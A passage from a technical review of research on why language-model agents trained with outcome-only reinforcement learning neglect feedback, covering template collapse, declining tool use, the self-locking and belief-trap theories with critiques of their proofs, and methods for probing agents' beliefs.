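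The "echo trap" that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *RAGEN* is mostly a loss of variety too. They trained small models on simple games. The agents' reasoning varied early in training but later settled into repeated phrases. The spread of rewards between attempts often shrank before performance fell. In one PPO run on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a slippery grid, the spread dropped at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. By contrast, the reward of Zou and colleagues' agents kept rising. One of the clearest examples of the echo trap comes from a single-turn game, which gives the agent no feedback to ignore.

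Some of the *RAGEN* examples come closer to neglect. The agent earned a high reward even though its reasoning was incoherent or didn't match the state of the game, but its actions may still have depended on what it observed. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the average length of the reasoning fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps. Agents trained without any reasoning succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 21.5% for agents trained with it, so the written reasoning probably contributed little to the agent's success.

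In the follow-up *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) report "template collapse", where an agent's reasoning still varies between attempts but no longer depends on the input. They split the total variety of the reasoning into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Here Z is the reasoning and X is everything the agent has seen so far. H(Z | X) is how much the reasoning varies for a fixed input, and the mutual information I(X;Z) is how much the reasoning depends on the input. Entropy measures track H(Z | X), which can stay high while I(X;Z) falls towards zero. Wang, Gui and colleagues estimated this dependence by checking which input in the batch made each piece of reasoning most probable. With 64 inputs, this check would find the correct input only 1.56% of the time if the reasoning ignored its input. The rate of correct matches declined well before task performance did.

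Template collapse and interaction under-utilisation are different ways of neglecting context. A medical agent that relies on the opening history and ignores every reply will still reason differently about different patients, so its I(X;Z) can stay high. Detecting its failure would require separating the opening history C from the replies O and measuring I(O;Z | C), which is how much its reasoning depends on the replies once the history is known.

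### Agents that stop looking

Some agents stop gathering information almost entirely. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a visual agent could zoom in on parts of an image to answer spatial questions. Its accuracy rose to 59.2% during training, while its use of the tool fell from around 20% early on to about 2% by step 80. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a similar change in an agent trained with ReTool, an existing method for teaching tool use. An agent that kept using its tools did better on new problems, which suggests the tools were still useful.

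*Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) reports a drop in both tool use and accuracy for an agent that looks up facts in a structured database. The agent went from three tool calls per question to one within 50 steps, and the share of its responses that contained the right answer fell from 46% to 12%. Zou and colleagues saw a milder narrowing of behaviour in a customer-service task, where the agent increasingly left repairs to the user.

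Fewer tool calls can also be a sign of skill. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) finds that the strongest agents thought for longer and made fewer calls, over 70% of which succeeded. The collapse is not inevitable either. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) finds that a visual agent trained only on outcomes kept some of the benefit of its tool calls while the harm from them fell. An agent that makes no calls is failing to seek evidence, but this does not show how it would treat evidence it received.

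In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, rewarding only an exact match with the right answer. After training, the smaller agent made no search, repeated a query or issued an invalid one in 23.4% of its attempts. It retrieved a passage containing the answer in 43.2% of these attempts, compared with 64.5% of the others. Hard questions may cause both the search faults and the failed retrievals, so the faults don't necessarily explain the whole difference. Two thirds of the failed retrievals involved none of these faults.

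The same agent also seems to have failed to use some of the evidence it found. It retrieved a passage containing the answer for 59.5% of questions but answered only 36.0% correctly, a gap of 23.5 points. The accuracies for faulty and clean attempts average to 44.5%, which would narrow the gap to 15 points. Part of the gap may come from correct answers marked wrong because they were worded differently, or from passages that contain the right words by coincidence. The rest would be a failure to absorb the evidence or act on it.

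Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute the bad searches to outcome-only training but didn't report how often the untrained models made the same mistakes. In a second experiment, they first rewarded the smaller agent only for retrieving the answer, which cut the share of faulty attempts to 14.6%. This stage had to be short because after about 50 steps the agent's answers abruptly got worse, even as its searches kept improving.

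They then switched the agent, which already searched fairly well, to the ordinary outcome reward. The share of faulty attempts fell further, to 7.0%, and retrieval improved slightly, from 62.6% to 64.5%. An agent trained on the outcome reward from the start still had faults in 23.4% of its attempts. This is consistent with the idea that outcome-based reinforcement learning can improve information gathering only if the agent already gathers enough information, although extra training could explain part of the difference.

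## Theory: how weak questioning and weak updating hold each other back

Zou and colleagues explain the flat training curves with a mathematical account of information self-locking. Asking a good question raises the reward only if the agent uses the answer, and using answers well raises it only if the questions bring useful answers. When both skills are weak, outcome-based reinforcement learning does little to strengthen either.

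### A toy model

The following toy model is only an illustration and does not come from their paper:

$$\text{accuracy} = p + q \times g$$

Here p is the share of cases the agent gets right from early context alone, q is the chance that its questions elicit useful evidence, and g is the chance that it absorbs that evidence. The learning signal for a skill is how much accuracy rises when the skill improves slightly. For p, the signal is always 1. For q, it is g, because better questions help only as often as the agent absorbs the answers. Likewise, the signal for g is q.

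| q | g | Signal for p | Signal for q | Signal for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When q and g are both 0.1, training pushes ten times harder on p than on q or g. Suppose training follows these signals until p rises from 0.2 to 0.5. By then q and g have grown only to about 0.135, so evidence contributes 0.018 to accuracy instead of 0.01. Accuracy has risen from 0.21 to 0.52, and less than 3% of that gain comes from evidence.

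If an agent instead starts with q and g at 0.5, the same amount of training raises both to about 0.67, and evidence supplies about 41% of the gain in accuracy. Agents trained with the same reward can therefore learn either to rely on early context or to use feedback, depending on the skills they start with.

The second row of the table resembles the full version of the film task, where almost any question is informative and reward rose sharply. The third row resembles the experiment in which a stronger updater processed the agent's replies, and good questions correlated more closely with reward.

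In the model, the three skills are equally easy to change, an assumption that favours the rarer ones. If training instead adjusts the log-odds of each skill, as it does when a network outputs probabilities, rare behaviour changes more slowly. With p at 0.2 and q and g at 0.1, training then pushes p about 18 times as hard as q or g.

In the model, the agent loses q × g when the replies are removed, and this product never falls during training. The model can therefore explain why most of the improvement comes from early context, but not why the medical agent's loss in the feedback ablation fell from 10.75 points to 5.50.

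### Measuring the two skills

In the formal account, belief quality is the probability the agent assigns to the truth. If the agent considers four diagnoses equally likely, its belief quality is 0.25. The hidden truth stays the same throughout an episode, and the same question in the same case always gets the same reply. The expected reward is a function f of the final belief quality, where f never decreases and its slope is at most L_R.

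Zou and colleagues define one index for each skill:

$$I_{\mathrm{AS}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Psi(\bar b_H)-\Psi(\bar b_0)\right], \qquad C_{\mathrm{BT}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big(\Psi(b_{t+1})-\Psi(b_t)\big)_+\right]$$

Ψ is belief quality, H is the number of turns, and a bar marks the beliefs of a perfect Bayesian updater. The action-selection index, I_AS, is the average gain in belief quality when the agent chooses the questions and this perfect updater processes the answers. If belief quality rises from 0.25 to 0.45 on average, I_AS is 0.20. The index therefore measures the value of the agent's questions separately from its ability to use the answers.

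The belief-tracking index, C_BT, adds up every rise in belief quality across the agent's own updates and ignores every fall. If an agent's belief in the right diagnosis goes from 0.25 to 0.35, back to 0.25 and up to 0.35 again, its C_BT is 0.20, although its belief has improved by only 0.10 overall.

An agent is in the locking regime when I_AS ≤ δ and C_BT ≤ ε, where δ and ε are small thresholds.

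Like the belief-tracking score in the training curves, C_BT also counts rises that come from the opening history instead of the replies. This makes it hard to place the trained medical agent in the locking regime. The agent was right in 55.50% of cases when every reply was "Unknown". If an even belief gives 25% accuracy and C_BT is at most 0.1, f must rise by at least 0.305 over a change in belief of 0.1, so L_R must be at least 3. An L_R this large is possible because a slight lead is enough to choose a diagnosis, but it weakens the bounds that follow.

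### Why the learning signals are small

The core of the theory is a pair of limits on the average size of the advantage:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|A^{\mathrm{as}}_t| \le L_R\,\kappa_{\mathrm{pr}}\,\kappa_{\mathrm{bt}}\,C_{\mathrm{BT}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|A^{\mathrm{bt}}_t| \le 2L_R\left(C_{\mathrm{BT}}+\kappa_{\mathrm{or}}\,I_{\mathrm{AS}}\right)$$

The first limit applies to questions and the second to updates. Each κ is a constant from one of the assumptions.

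The derivation of the first limit compares two questions the agent might ask at the same point. One is worth more only if it leads to a better final belief. The proof assumes that bad updates do the same average harm after either question, so only the rises in belief quality can differ. It also assumes that the expected rise in one turn is at most κ_bt × C_BT. The constant κ_pr limits how much a difference at one turn can grow by the end, and L_R converts the final difference into reward.

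If all the constants are 1 and C_BT is 0.02, the best and worst questions differ by at most 2 percentage points in expected accuracy. At a success rate near 50%, a 2-point difference reaches two standard errors after about 5,000 consultations with each question, compared with about 50 for a 20-point difference.

The limit for updates depends on both indices. The agent's final belief quality can't exceed its current belief quality plus whatever it learns afterwards, and the proof caps this later learning at what a perfect updater could learn from the remaining questions. If those questions are poor, good and bad updates lead to similar results.

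### The theorem and the escape time

Theorem 3.4 turns these limits on the advantage into limits on improvement:

$$\Delta^+ I_{\mathrm{AS}} \le \alpha\,\eta\,C_{\mathrm{BT}} + o(\eta)$$

$$\Delta^+ C_{\mathrm{BT}} \le \beta_C\,\eta\,C_{\mathrm{BT}} + \beta_I\,\eta\,I_{\mathrm{AS}} + o(\eta)$$

Δ⁺ is the increase in an index after one training update, or zero if the index falls. The step size is η, and o(η) is a remainder that becomes negligible for small steps.

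The first inequality limits the improvement in questioning to η × α × C_BT. This limit does not include I_AS, so an agent that already questions well does not improve its questioning any faster. That improvement depends entirely on how well the agent updates. In the second inequality, updating can improve through better questions (β_I) or through better use of the same evidence (β_C). Zou and colleagues use this difference to explain why only belief tracking improved in their training curves.

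Suppose η is 0.01, α is 1, β_I and β_C are 0.5 each, and both indices start at 0.02. Each index can then rise by at most 0.0002 in the first update, or 1% of its value. Growth of 1% per update compounds, which leads to the theorem's minimum escape time. Ignoring the remainder,

$$K = \frac{1}{\eta m}\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{I_{\mathrm{AS}}(\omega_0)} = \frac{1}{0.01\times 1}\ln\frac{0.1}{0.02} \approx 161,$$

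where m is the larger of α and β_I + β_C, ω₀ stands for the agent's starting parameters and the threshold ε is 0.1. The agent needs at least about 161 updates to leave the locking regime. If both indices started ten times lower, at 0.002, the minimum would rise by only about 230 updates, because it depends on the logarithm of the starting value.

The bound gives only a minimum time for escape, so an agent could escape soon afterwards. It therefore does not establish Zou and colleagues' conclusion that an agent in this regime is unlikely to recover without help. The bound does allow for a very slow start, as in the toy model, where q and g also grow exponentially from a low level.

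The minimum number of updates depends on constants that nobody has estimated. A minimum of 161 would cover most of a 200-update PPO run, but that figure comes from made-up constants. The experiments used a learning rate of one millionth. If η is that rate, the minimum is 1.6 million updates when m is 1 and less than two when m is a million. The theorem therefore shows how a lock could arise but does not predict that these runs would be locked.

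The formula also depends on an unstated condition, that C_BT starts no higher than I_AS. The proof tracks the larger of the two indices but uses the starting value of I_AS. If I_AS started at 0.02 and C_BT at 0.08, the guaranteed minimum would be 22 updates instead of 161.

Finally, the theorem is about two artificial updates, one that follows only the gradient for questioning and one that follows only the gradient for belief tracking. In a real update, both gradients change the same parameters, so learning to read replies might directly improve the agent's questions, and the theorem does not bound this effect.

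### Assumptions and gaps in the proof

The assumption about harmful updates is the most doubtful. Suppose diagnosis B is right and the agent asks the 40-year-old woman about alcohol. It misreads her reply about drinking wine in place of meals, and its belief in B falls by 0.1. A question she can't answer would have done no harm. The useless question is then worth more to this agent than the informative one, even if C_BT is zero, so training will favour it. So if harm depends on the question, outcome rewards can make questioning worse, which may explain the runs where action selection declined.

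The limit on how much the agent absorbs in one turn causes a different problem. Suppose the agent asks a decisive question in 1% of consultations, the reply raises its belief in the right diagnosis by 0.5, and nothing else it asks has any effect. C_BT is then 0.005, and κ_bt has to be at least 100 to cover the decisive question. With κ_bt that large, the bound on the value of questions is no longer small. But assuming a small κ_bt rules out rare successes that the agent absorbs well, which are just the kind of event reinforcement learning can learn from.

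The proof of the limit for updates includes the starting belief quality as an extra term. Zou and colleagues remove it, arguing that it is the same for every update and acts as a common baseline. With four equally likely diagnoses, the term is 0.25. If both indices are 0.02 and the constants are 1, keeping it raises the limit from 0.08 to 0.58, which is very loose for rewards between 0 and 1.

The step fails because an agent can lose the belief quality it started with. Suppose a consultation has one useless question, after which the agent leaves its belief in the right diagnosis at 0.25 half the time and wrongly lowers it to 0 the other half. Even a perfect updater could learn nothing from the question, and the agent's belief never rises, so both indices are zero and so is the limit on the advantage. But if the expected reward equals the final belief quality, the two updates earn 0.25 and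 0, and their advantages are +0.125 and −0.125. This gives training a clear signal in favour of leaving the belief alone, which the indices don't reflect because they don't measure falls in belief quality.

Another step in the proof wrongly moves the reward function f outside an expectation. It values a question by applying f to the average final belief quality, when it should average f over the possible outcomes. The two values are close if f is nearly linear. But suppose the agent is right only when its belief in the truth exceeds 0.5. One question always raises that belief from 0.25 to 0.40. Another raises it to 0.55 half the time and otherwise leaves it at 0.25. Both give an average of 0.40, so the proof assigns them the same value, but the first never produces a right answer and the second does so half the time. A steep but continuous version of the 0.5 rule gives nearly the same result.

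The proof also relies on an unlisted assumption that the agent's future gains in belief quality can't exceed what a perfect updater would learn from the remaining questions. An agent that gradually incorporates the opening history into its scores violates this assumption, because its belief in the right diagnosis can rise without any useful reply. This gap matters more than the others because the theory is supposed to explain greater reliance on early context.

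The formal result needs these steps, though the basic argument about missing credit doesn't. As it stands, the result applies best to tasks where the reward is nearly proportional to the final belief and bad updates do little damage.

### Why an agent might become more stubborn

Theorem 3.4 limits how fast the two skills can improve. It gives no reason for either to decline, though Zou and colleagues note that it does not rule out a decline. Flat training curves fit this limit well, but the rise in belief consistency needs a further explanation.

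They argue informally that when questions bring little evidence, training favours shortcuts that work without interaction, and relying on those shortcuts further reduces exploration and the use of evidence. In the toy model, the strong signal for p represents this preference for shortcuts. The formal model has no separate term for early context, because it treats the agent's first belief as one more belief-tracking decision. The shortcut argument therefore rests mainly on the feedback ablation, the same result it is meant to explain.

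Two changes to the toy model show how the argument could work. In the first, evidence helps only in cases that the agent would otherwise get wrong:

$$\text{accuracy} = p + (1-p)\,q\,g$$

If p rises from 0.305 to 0.555, as accuracy without replies did in the ablation, the learning signals for q and g shrink by 36%. The loss from removing the replies shrinks by the same proportion, from 10.75 points to about 6.9. Roughly three quarters of the observed fall to 5.50 can therefore occur without any decline in questioning or updating.

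The second change allows revisions to do harm. Suppose the agent revises its first judgement with probability u. A revision corrects a wrong judgement with probability r and spoils a right one with probability s:

$$\text{accuracy} = p + u\left[(1-p)\,r - p\,s\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the learning signal for revising. If r is 0.3 and s is 0.2, the signal is about +0.15 when p is 0.305 and only +0.02 when p is 0.555. When p is above 0.6, the signal is negative and training teaches the agent to revise less, even though its handling of replies has not become worse. Its first judgement is right more often, so revising has more chances to replace a right judgement with a wrong one, and the agent updates badly enough that keeping its first judgement works better on average.

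This version does predict growing stubbornness, and also when the growth should stop. If s is 0.05, the signal stays positive until p reaches about 0.86, so an agent that rarely spoils a right judgement should keep learning to revise. Splitting the test results by whether the first judgement was right would also test this prediction.

### The belief trap

The same group, Zou and colleagues, had already published a related theory at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. It describes how an agent's belief can drift away from the truth within a single episode, after which its actions become repetitive or uninformative. This belief trap develops from one turn to the next, whereas self-locking persists over many training updates.

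Here the measure of belief is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the truth. This deviation is 0 when the agent is certain of the truth, about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 1.39 at 0.25 and 3.0 at 0.05. The main assumption is that an agent's updates get worse, compared with Bayes' rule, as its deviation grows:

$$c_\theta(b) \ge m_\theta\,\Psi(b) - c_0$$

Ψ is the deviation, so lower values are better. The update error c_θ is how much larger the deviation is after the agent's update than after a Bayesian one. The inequality applies once Ψ is above some threshold U₀.

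Suppose a perfect update would reduce the deviation by 0.5 per turn, and the agent's error adds back 0.3 times its current deviation. The deviation then falls by 0.2 per turn when it is 1, but rises by 0.1 per turn when it is 2. The two effects cancel at a deviation of about 1.67, where the agent gives the truth a probability of 0.19. Below that probability, asking more questions is expected to move the agent further from the truth.

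Zou and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind exists under their assumptions, but the one they derive is far more extreme:

$$U = \max\left\{U_0,\ \frac{\Psi^\star_1+\bar B+c_0}{m_\theta}\right\}, \qquad \bar B = 2\left(\frac{1}{\eta}-L_\pi\ln\eta\right)$$

In this formula, η is the smallest probability any reply can have, Ψ*₁ is the starting deviation of a perfect reasoner, and L_π measures how strongly the choice of question depends on the belief. With two possible replies, η is at most 0.5, so B̄ is at least 4. If m_θ is 0.5 and there are four equally likely diagnoses, U is at least 10.8. The proof then covers only agents that give the truth a probability of about 1 in 48,000 or less. Traps may well begin much earlier, but the theorem does not show this.

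They describe the trap as absorbing, meaning that an agent can't leave once it has entered, but the proof shows only that the expected deviation stops falling. For example, an agent just above the threshold could move up or down by 1 with equal probability. This satisfies the theorem, yet half the time the agent would leave the trap on the next turn.

A further result gives a maximum time before an agent enters the trap. It applies only if even the perfect reasoner remains well short of the truth until then. With the same two replies and four diagnoses, the condition can hold only if m_θ is above 2.9.

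Zou and colleagues tested the assumption of growing errors with more than 150,000 updates by Qwen2.5 models on a film-preference task. They couldn't observe the models' beliefs or compute exact Bayesian updates, so they measured deviation as the squared distance between the estimated and true preferences and used a simple statistical rule in place of the ideal updater. They then fitted a line to the tenth percentile of the errors at different deviations. The slope was 0.097 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.466 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

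Both slopes are positive, as the assumption requires. But the paper suggests elsewhere that weaker models might have larger slopes and fall into traps more easily, whereas here the larger model has the steeper slope. The slopes are hard to compare because the two fits cover different ranges, starting at a deviation of 10 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger. The fitted lower limit on the error is also negative until the deviation reaches about 31 for the smaller model and 3.3 for the larger. Below those points, the fit doesn't establish that the agent updates worse than the simple rule.

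### How a useless ending can penalise good questions

The belief trap also affects training. Suppose the agent asks four good questions about weight loss, mood, sleep and concentration, then spends 16 turns repeating itself and misreading the replies. It gives the wrong diagnosis, and the failure counts against the good questions as well.

Zou and colleagues formalise this for algorithms with a critic, such as PPO. They assume that the critic's prediction rises with the agent's belief in the truth, and that inside the trap this belief falls by at least ρ_b per turn on average. If κ_V is the minimum slope of the critic's prediction, and the algorithm does not discount later turns, the expected advantage of an early action is negative when

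$$\kappa_V\,\rho_b > \frac{\Delta}{L}.$$

Δ is the number of turns from the action to the start of the trap, and L is the length of the useless tail. For a prefix of four turns and a tail of 16, the threshold is 4/16 = 0.25, so the critic's prediction must be guaranteed to fall by more than 0.25 per turn.

Over 16 turns, this would add up to a fall of more than 4. But the critic's predictions lie between 0 and 1 in the proof, so they can fall by at most 1 in total. The condition as stated cannot hold for any choice of lengths, because it always requires a total fall greater than Δ, and Δ is at least 1.

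The proof allows the critic's prediction to rise by as much as 1 on every turn before the trap, or 4 in this example, although the total rise can't exceed 1. This is easy to fix by comparing the actual rise with the actual fall. Suppose the good questions raise the prediction from 0.3 to 0.6, and it then falls by 0.025 on each of the 16 useless turns, to 0.2. If 0.2 is the true average reward at that point, the expected advantage of the first question is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Any fall of more than about 0.019 per turn would make the advantage negative. Ending the episode at the start of the trap and crediting the agent with the prediction of 0.6 would make the advantage +0.3, which is why the paper proposes truncating such episodes.

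The repaired argument still depends on an inaccurate critic. If the critic accounted for the 16 useless turns that follow, it would not have predicted 0.6 after the good questions. When the reward comes only at the end, an accurate critic's prediction does not change on average. In the example it would stay near 0.2 throughout, so the good questions would have an advantage close to zero. They would lose their credit but would not be penalised, as self-locking also predicts.

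Zou and colleagues' main experimental check can't distinguish these cases. They averaged the advantages of the first 500 tokens in failed episodes only, and these were lower without truncation. But with their PPO training settings, the advantage in a failed episode is zero minus the critic's prediction, so it is negative whenever the critic predicted some chance of success. Early advantages were also lower with longer turn limits, over a range of 6 to 15 turns. This result is more telling and fits a harmful tail, but a critic that predicts more success when the agent has more turns would produce the same pattern.

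### How the two theories fit together

| | Self-locking | Belief trap |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent gets stuck | Over many training updates | Over the turns of one episode |
| Weak belief tracking | Updates rarely raise the belief in the truth | Updates get worse as the belief moves away from the truth |
| Replies | The question and the hidden truth fix the reply | Every reply is possible whatever the truth is |
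| Credit for good early questions | Close to zero | Possibly negative |

The theories make incompatible assumptions about feedback. In the self-locking model, one reply can rule out a hypothesis completely. This can't happen under the belief-trap theorem, whose proof assumes that every reply has at least a minimum positive probability under every hypothesis. In the film task, the user's weights determine the answer, so "Yes" is impossible for some weights. The task therefore fits the self-locking model but violates the belief-trap theorem's minimum-probability condition, even though Zou and colleagues used the task to test that theorem's main assumption.

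Self-locking and the belief trap are compatible as explanations of training. Self-locking leaves good questions with little credit, and a long run of useless turns after the agent is trapped could turn that small credit into a penalty. Together they could explain why an agent's questions get worse rather than just failing to improve. The belief trap does not explain greater belief consistency, because in the version that produces negative advantages, a trapped agent's belief keeps moving away from the truth.

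In both theories, the model is already weak at belief tracking before training. Reinforcement learning fails to fix this weakness, but it makes the agent neglect new evidence more only if shortcuts or misplaced penalties worsen its use of feedback. Both theories also imply that the problem can be fixed if the agent's initial skills are good enough. This is consistent with the results of Wang, Wei and colleagues, who first trained a search agent to retrieve answers and found that its searches kept improving after they switched to the ordinary outcome reward.

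Varying the length of the consultations is one way to tell the theories apart. If the medical agent's problem is that it can't use the replies, training it with limits of 4, 8 and 16 turns should make little difference. If the problem is useless endings, its early questions should get worse as the limit rises, especially when the extra turns add no new evidence.

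## Reading agents' beliefs before and after new evidence

Researchers read an agent's belief before and after it receives a reply and compare it with what the evidence supports. This lets them tell whether an agent that answers wrongly failed to take in the evidence or took it in and then ignored it. They have found both failures, but few have compared the same agent before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning.

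### Three ways to read a belief

The simplest way to read an agent's beliefs is to ask the agent to state them. Zou and colleagues have the medical agent write a support score for each diagnosis, and other researchers have agents list the answers they still consider possible. The agent may not act on what it writes, though, and writing it can change what the agent does next. When Sin and colleagues had untrained models write such a list before each action, accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points on average and by 11.6 in one case. The beliefs an agent states also depend on the form of the question. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, found that a model could rank a correct hypothesis first and still leave it out of its list of hypotheses that fit the evidence.

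A second way to read an agent's beliefs is to measure the probability that the model assigns to an answer. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so researchers can add a phrase such as "The diagnosis is" to a copy of the consultation and read off the probability of B. The phrase is only in the copy, so it doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. But the result depends on the wording, and researchers who track only the right answer can't see which wrong answer is becoming more probable. A word can also become more probable because the conversation is about something related. In a guessing game, a question about animals might make "cat" more probable even when the reply rules animals out. Changing the reply from "No" to "Yes" in the transcript would show whether the probability depends on the reply or only on the topic.

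The third way is to look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples so that the sum predicts, for instance, whether the evidence favours diagnosis B. A probe can find information that doesn't appear in the model's output. However, the patient's remark about weight loss is part of the model's input, so the activations will probably carry some trace of it whether or not the model uses it. The probe may also learn to do part of the diagnosis itself. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the model's choice changes.

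### Observations that leave the belief wrong

Wang, Leong and colleagues used the second method on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. They collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed, from agents trained either by imitating expert demonstrations or by reinforcement learning. For each case, they wrote a yes-or-no question about the ignored fact and compared the model's logits (raw scores, before conversion to probabilities) for "yes" and "no".

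Models may lean towards "yes" or "no" whatever the situation, so they subtracted the lean that the same question produces without any history:

$$\beta = \left(\ell_{\text{yes}}-\ell_{\text{no}}\right)_{\text{with history}} - \left(\ell_{\text{yes}}-\ell_{\text{no}}\right)_{\text{without history}}$$

They then reversed the sign of β wherever the true answer was "no", so a positive value always means a correct belief.

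Wang, Leong and colleagues read the agent's belief at three points. Before the action that led to the observation, it was close to zero, so the agent had no firm view. After the action but before the observation, it was strong and wrong. The observation moved it slightly in the right direction, but it stayed wrong, both for agents that had learned from demonstrations and for those trained by reinforcement learning. They call this "belief inertia". When they cut the history to the last two turns, 95% of the cases still showed it, so it is not just a matter of information getting lost in a long history.

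The third reading's result was almost certain in advance, because the study chose cases in which the agent's next thought ignored the observation, and the probe usually agrees with the next thought. In a separate check on 100 cases, it agreed 92% of the time when the thought implied "yes" and 96% when it implied "no". The second reading is more informative because it suggests that the error begins as a wrong expectation about the action's result. But the study has no comparison group of cases in which the agent took the observation into account. If equally strong wrong expectations often came before those too, they would not explain why the agent ignored the observation in the chosen cases.

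Because of how the 100 cases were selected, they can't show how often agents neglect observations, or whether reinforcement learning makes them do it more. The correction for a lean towards "yes" also makes it harder to interpret which beliefs are "wrong", because the corrected belief can differ from the answer the model would favour. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" over "no" are 0.5 with the history and 1.2 without it. The corrected value is −0.7, which counts as a belief in "no", although the model with the history would still choose "yes" over "no" with a probability of 62%.

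Wang, Leong and colleagues then tested whether correcting the agents' beliefs would fix their behaviour. They added a description of the true state of the environment to the history in the same 100 cases. The probed belief became correct on average and the agents completed markedly more of the tasks, which suggests that they could act on the fact once they believed it. But the description may contain more information than the observation the agents ignored, and it comes last in the prompt, where it is easy to use. A fairer control would repeat only the observation.

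The proposed remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, has the agent write what it expected to see, compare that with what it saw, and then write a new belief. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, this raised success on unfamiliar household tasks from 70.8% to 79.1%. The agent's beliefs were also correct on the 100 neglect cases. That second result is weaker than it looks because the cases were chosen for other agents' failures, and almost any different agent would fail on fewer of them. The agent also already has the observation when it writes its "expectation", so the first step isn't a real prediction.

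### Twenty Questions

An agent may learn little from a reply because it asked a poor question or because it failed to update its beliefs. Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents*, separated these causes in Twenty Questions, where the agent tries to identify a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. After each turn, they measured the log-probability that the model gave to the true word. Qwen3 models struggled to update their beliefs even when the researchers controlled for question quality. Fine-tuning enabled smaller models to make coherent updates.

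Much the same group reported a more favourable result in a follow-up, *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026). They gave Qwen3 models the transcripts of games played by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, added the phrase "Is the secret", and measured the probability that the Qwen3 models gave to the true word. This probability rose steadily over the turns, and faster in games that DeepSeek-V3.2 went on to win. The two results are compatible if the models update in the right direction but by too little. The difference between won and lost games is weaker evidence about updating, because the winning games probably contained better questions.

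The follow-up also compares belief updates before and after reinforcement learning, which is rare. All the agents started from a model trained on demonstrations. In the 4-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning that scored whole games raised the success rate from 13.3% to 24.4%, but belief in the true word grew over a game about as much as it had in the starting model. Adding a reward for gains in that belief made it grow more and raised the success rate to 33.7%. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, both kinds of training raised the success rate, but neither visibly changed the belief curves.

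In this game, reinforcement learning nearly doubled the success rate without weakening the agent's belief updates. However, the whole-game reward depended on repeated questions and game length as well as the outcome, with penalties for repeating questions and for long games. Those penalties may have prevented some of the decline in questioning that Zou and colleagues saw.

### Answering before the evidence is in

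Both of these methods check the belief against the truth. But an agent with little evidence should be unsure, and one that names the right answer may only be guessing. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin and colleagues therefore compare each answer with the exact posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule gives for the evidence seen so far. They can do this because their simulator knows the rules of each task and can go through every possible hidden state:

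$$P(\theta \mid \text{evidence}) = \frac{P(\theta)\,L(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,L(\theta')}$$

Here θ is a possible hidden state, such as "the cylinder is under cup 4", and P(θ) is its prior probability. L(θ) is the probability of the agent's observations in that state, given the actions it took. In these tasks, an action always gives the same observation in the same hidden state, so L(θ) is either 0 or 1. Calculating the posterior then means crossing out every state that contradicts an observation and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With four cups, the posterior probability of the best answer is 1/4 at the start, 1/3 after one lift that doesn't reveal the cylinder, 1/2 after two and 1 after three.

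They call an answer premature if the agent commits to it while the most probable answer has a posterior probability below 0.95. In the cups task, any threshold above one half gives the same result. The agents' prompts included an instruction to answer only once the evidence identified the answer, so a premature answer also breaks that instruction.

Sin and colleagues tested three vision-language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on HiddenGames, Pro-Worlds and RoboQuest. HiddenGames is a set of seven tasks, including the cups and Minesweeper. In Pro-Worlds, the agent moves a small window over a larger picture, at most 35 times, before choosing from a list of candidates. RoboQuest has kitchen tasks, such as finding an odd parcel by weighing. It has no exact posterior, so an answer counts as premature if the agent gives it before meeting all of the task's evidence requirements. The table gives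 the range across the three models.

| Premature answers (%) | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80.8–97.4 | 98.0–100 | 52.8–72.1 |
| Untrained, writing a belief line | 64.2–95.1 | 95.8–100 | 48.5–61.8 |
| After training with the posterior | 34.5–43.1 | 83.7–90.4 | 20.0–28.9 |

The belief line is the agent's own list of the answers that are still possible. It matched the exact posterior on just under half of all turns in HiddenGames and on 76–82% of turns in Pro-Worlds. The untrained models therefore often answered even though their belief lines correctly showed that the evidence was incomplete.

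The models answered prematurely about as often after outcome-based reinforcement learning as before it. Across the three benchmarks combined, premature answers made up 76%, 87% and 85% of all answers from the three untrained models, and 73%, 89% and 86% after GRPO on the final result. This is only weak evidence about successful outcome training, because the agents' success on the training tasks did not rise either. By the end of training, between 19% and 53% of the groups of attempts contained no successful attempt and so provided no learning signal. Zou and colleagues' agents, by contrast, learned to earn more reward.

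### Rewarding the action, the belief or both

Sin and colleagues' training method, Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs, uses the posterior to score each turn. A teacher program looks ahead from the current posterior. It scores an answer by the logarithm of its chance of being right, with a small discount for time, and a further step by how good the agent's position will be, on average, once it sees the result. When the cylinder must be under cup 2 or cup 4, an immediate answer has at most an even chance of being right, while one more lift would show which cup hides it, so the teacher would almost certainly lift a cup.

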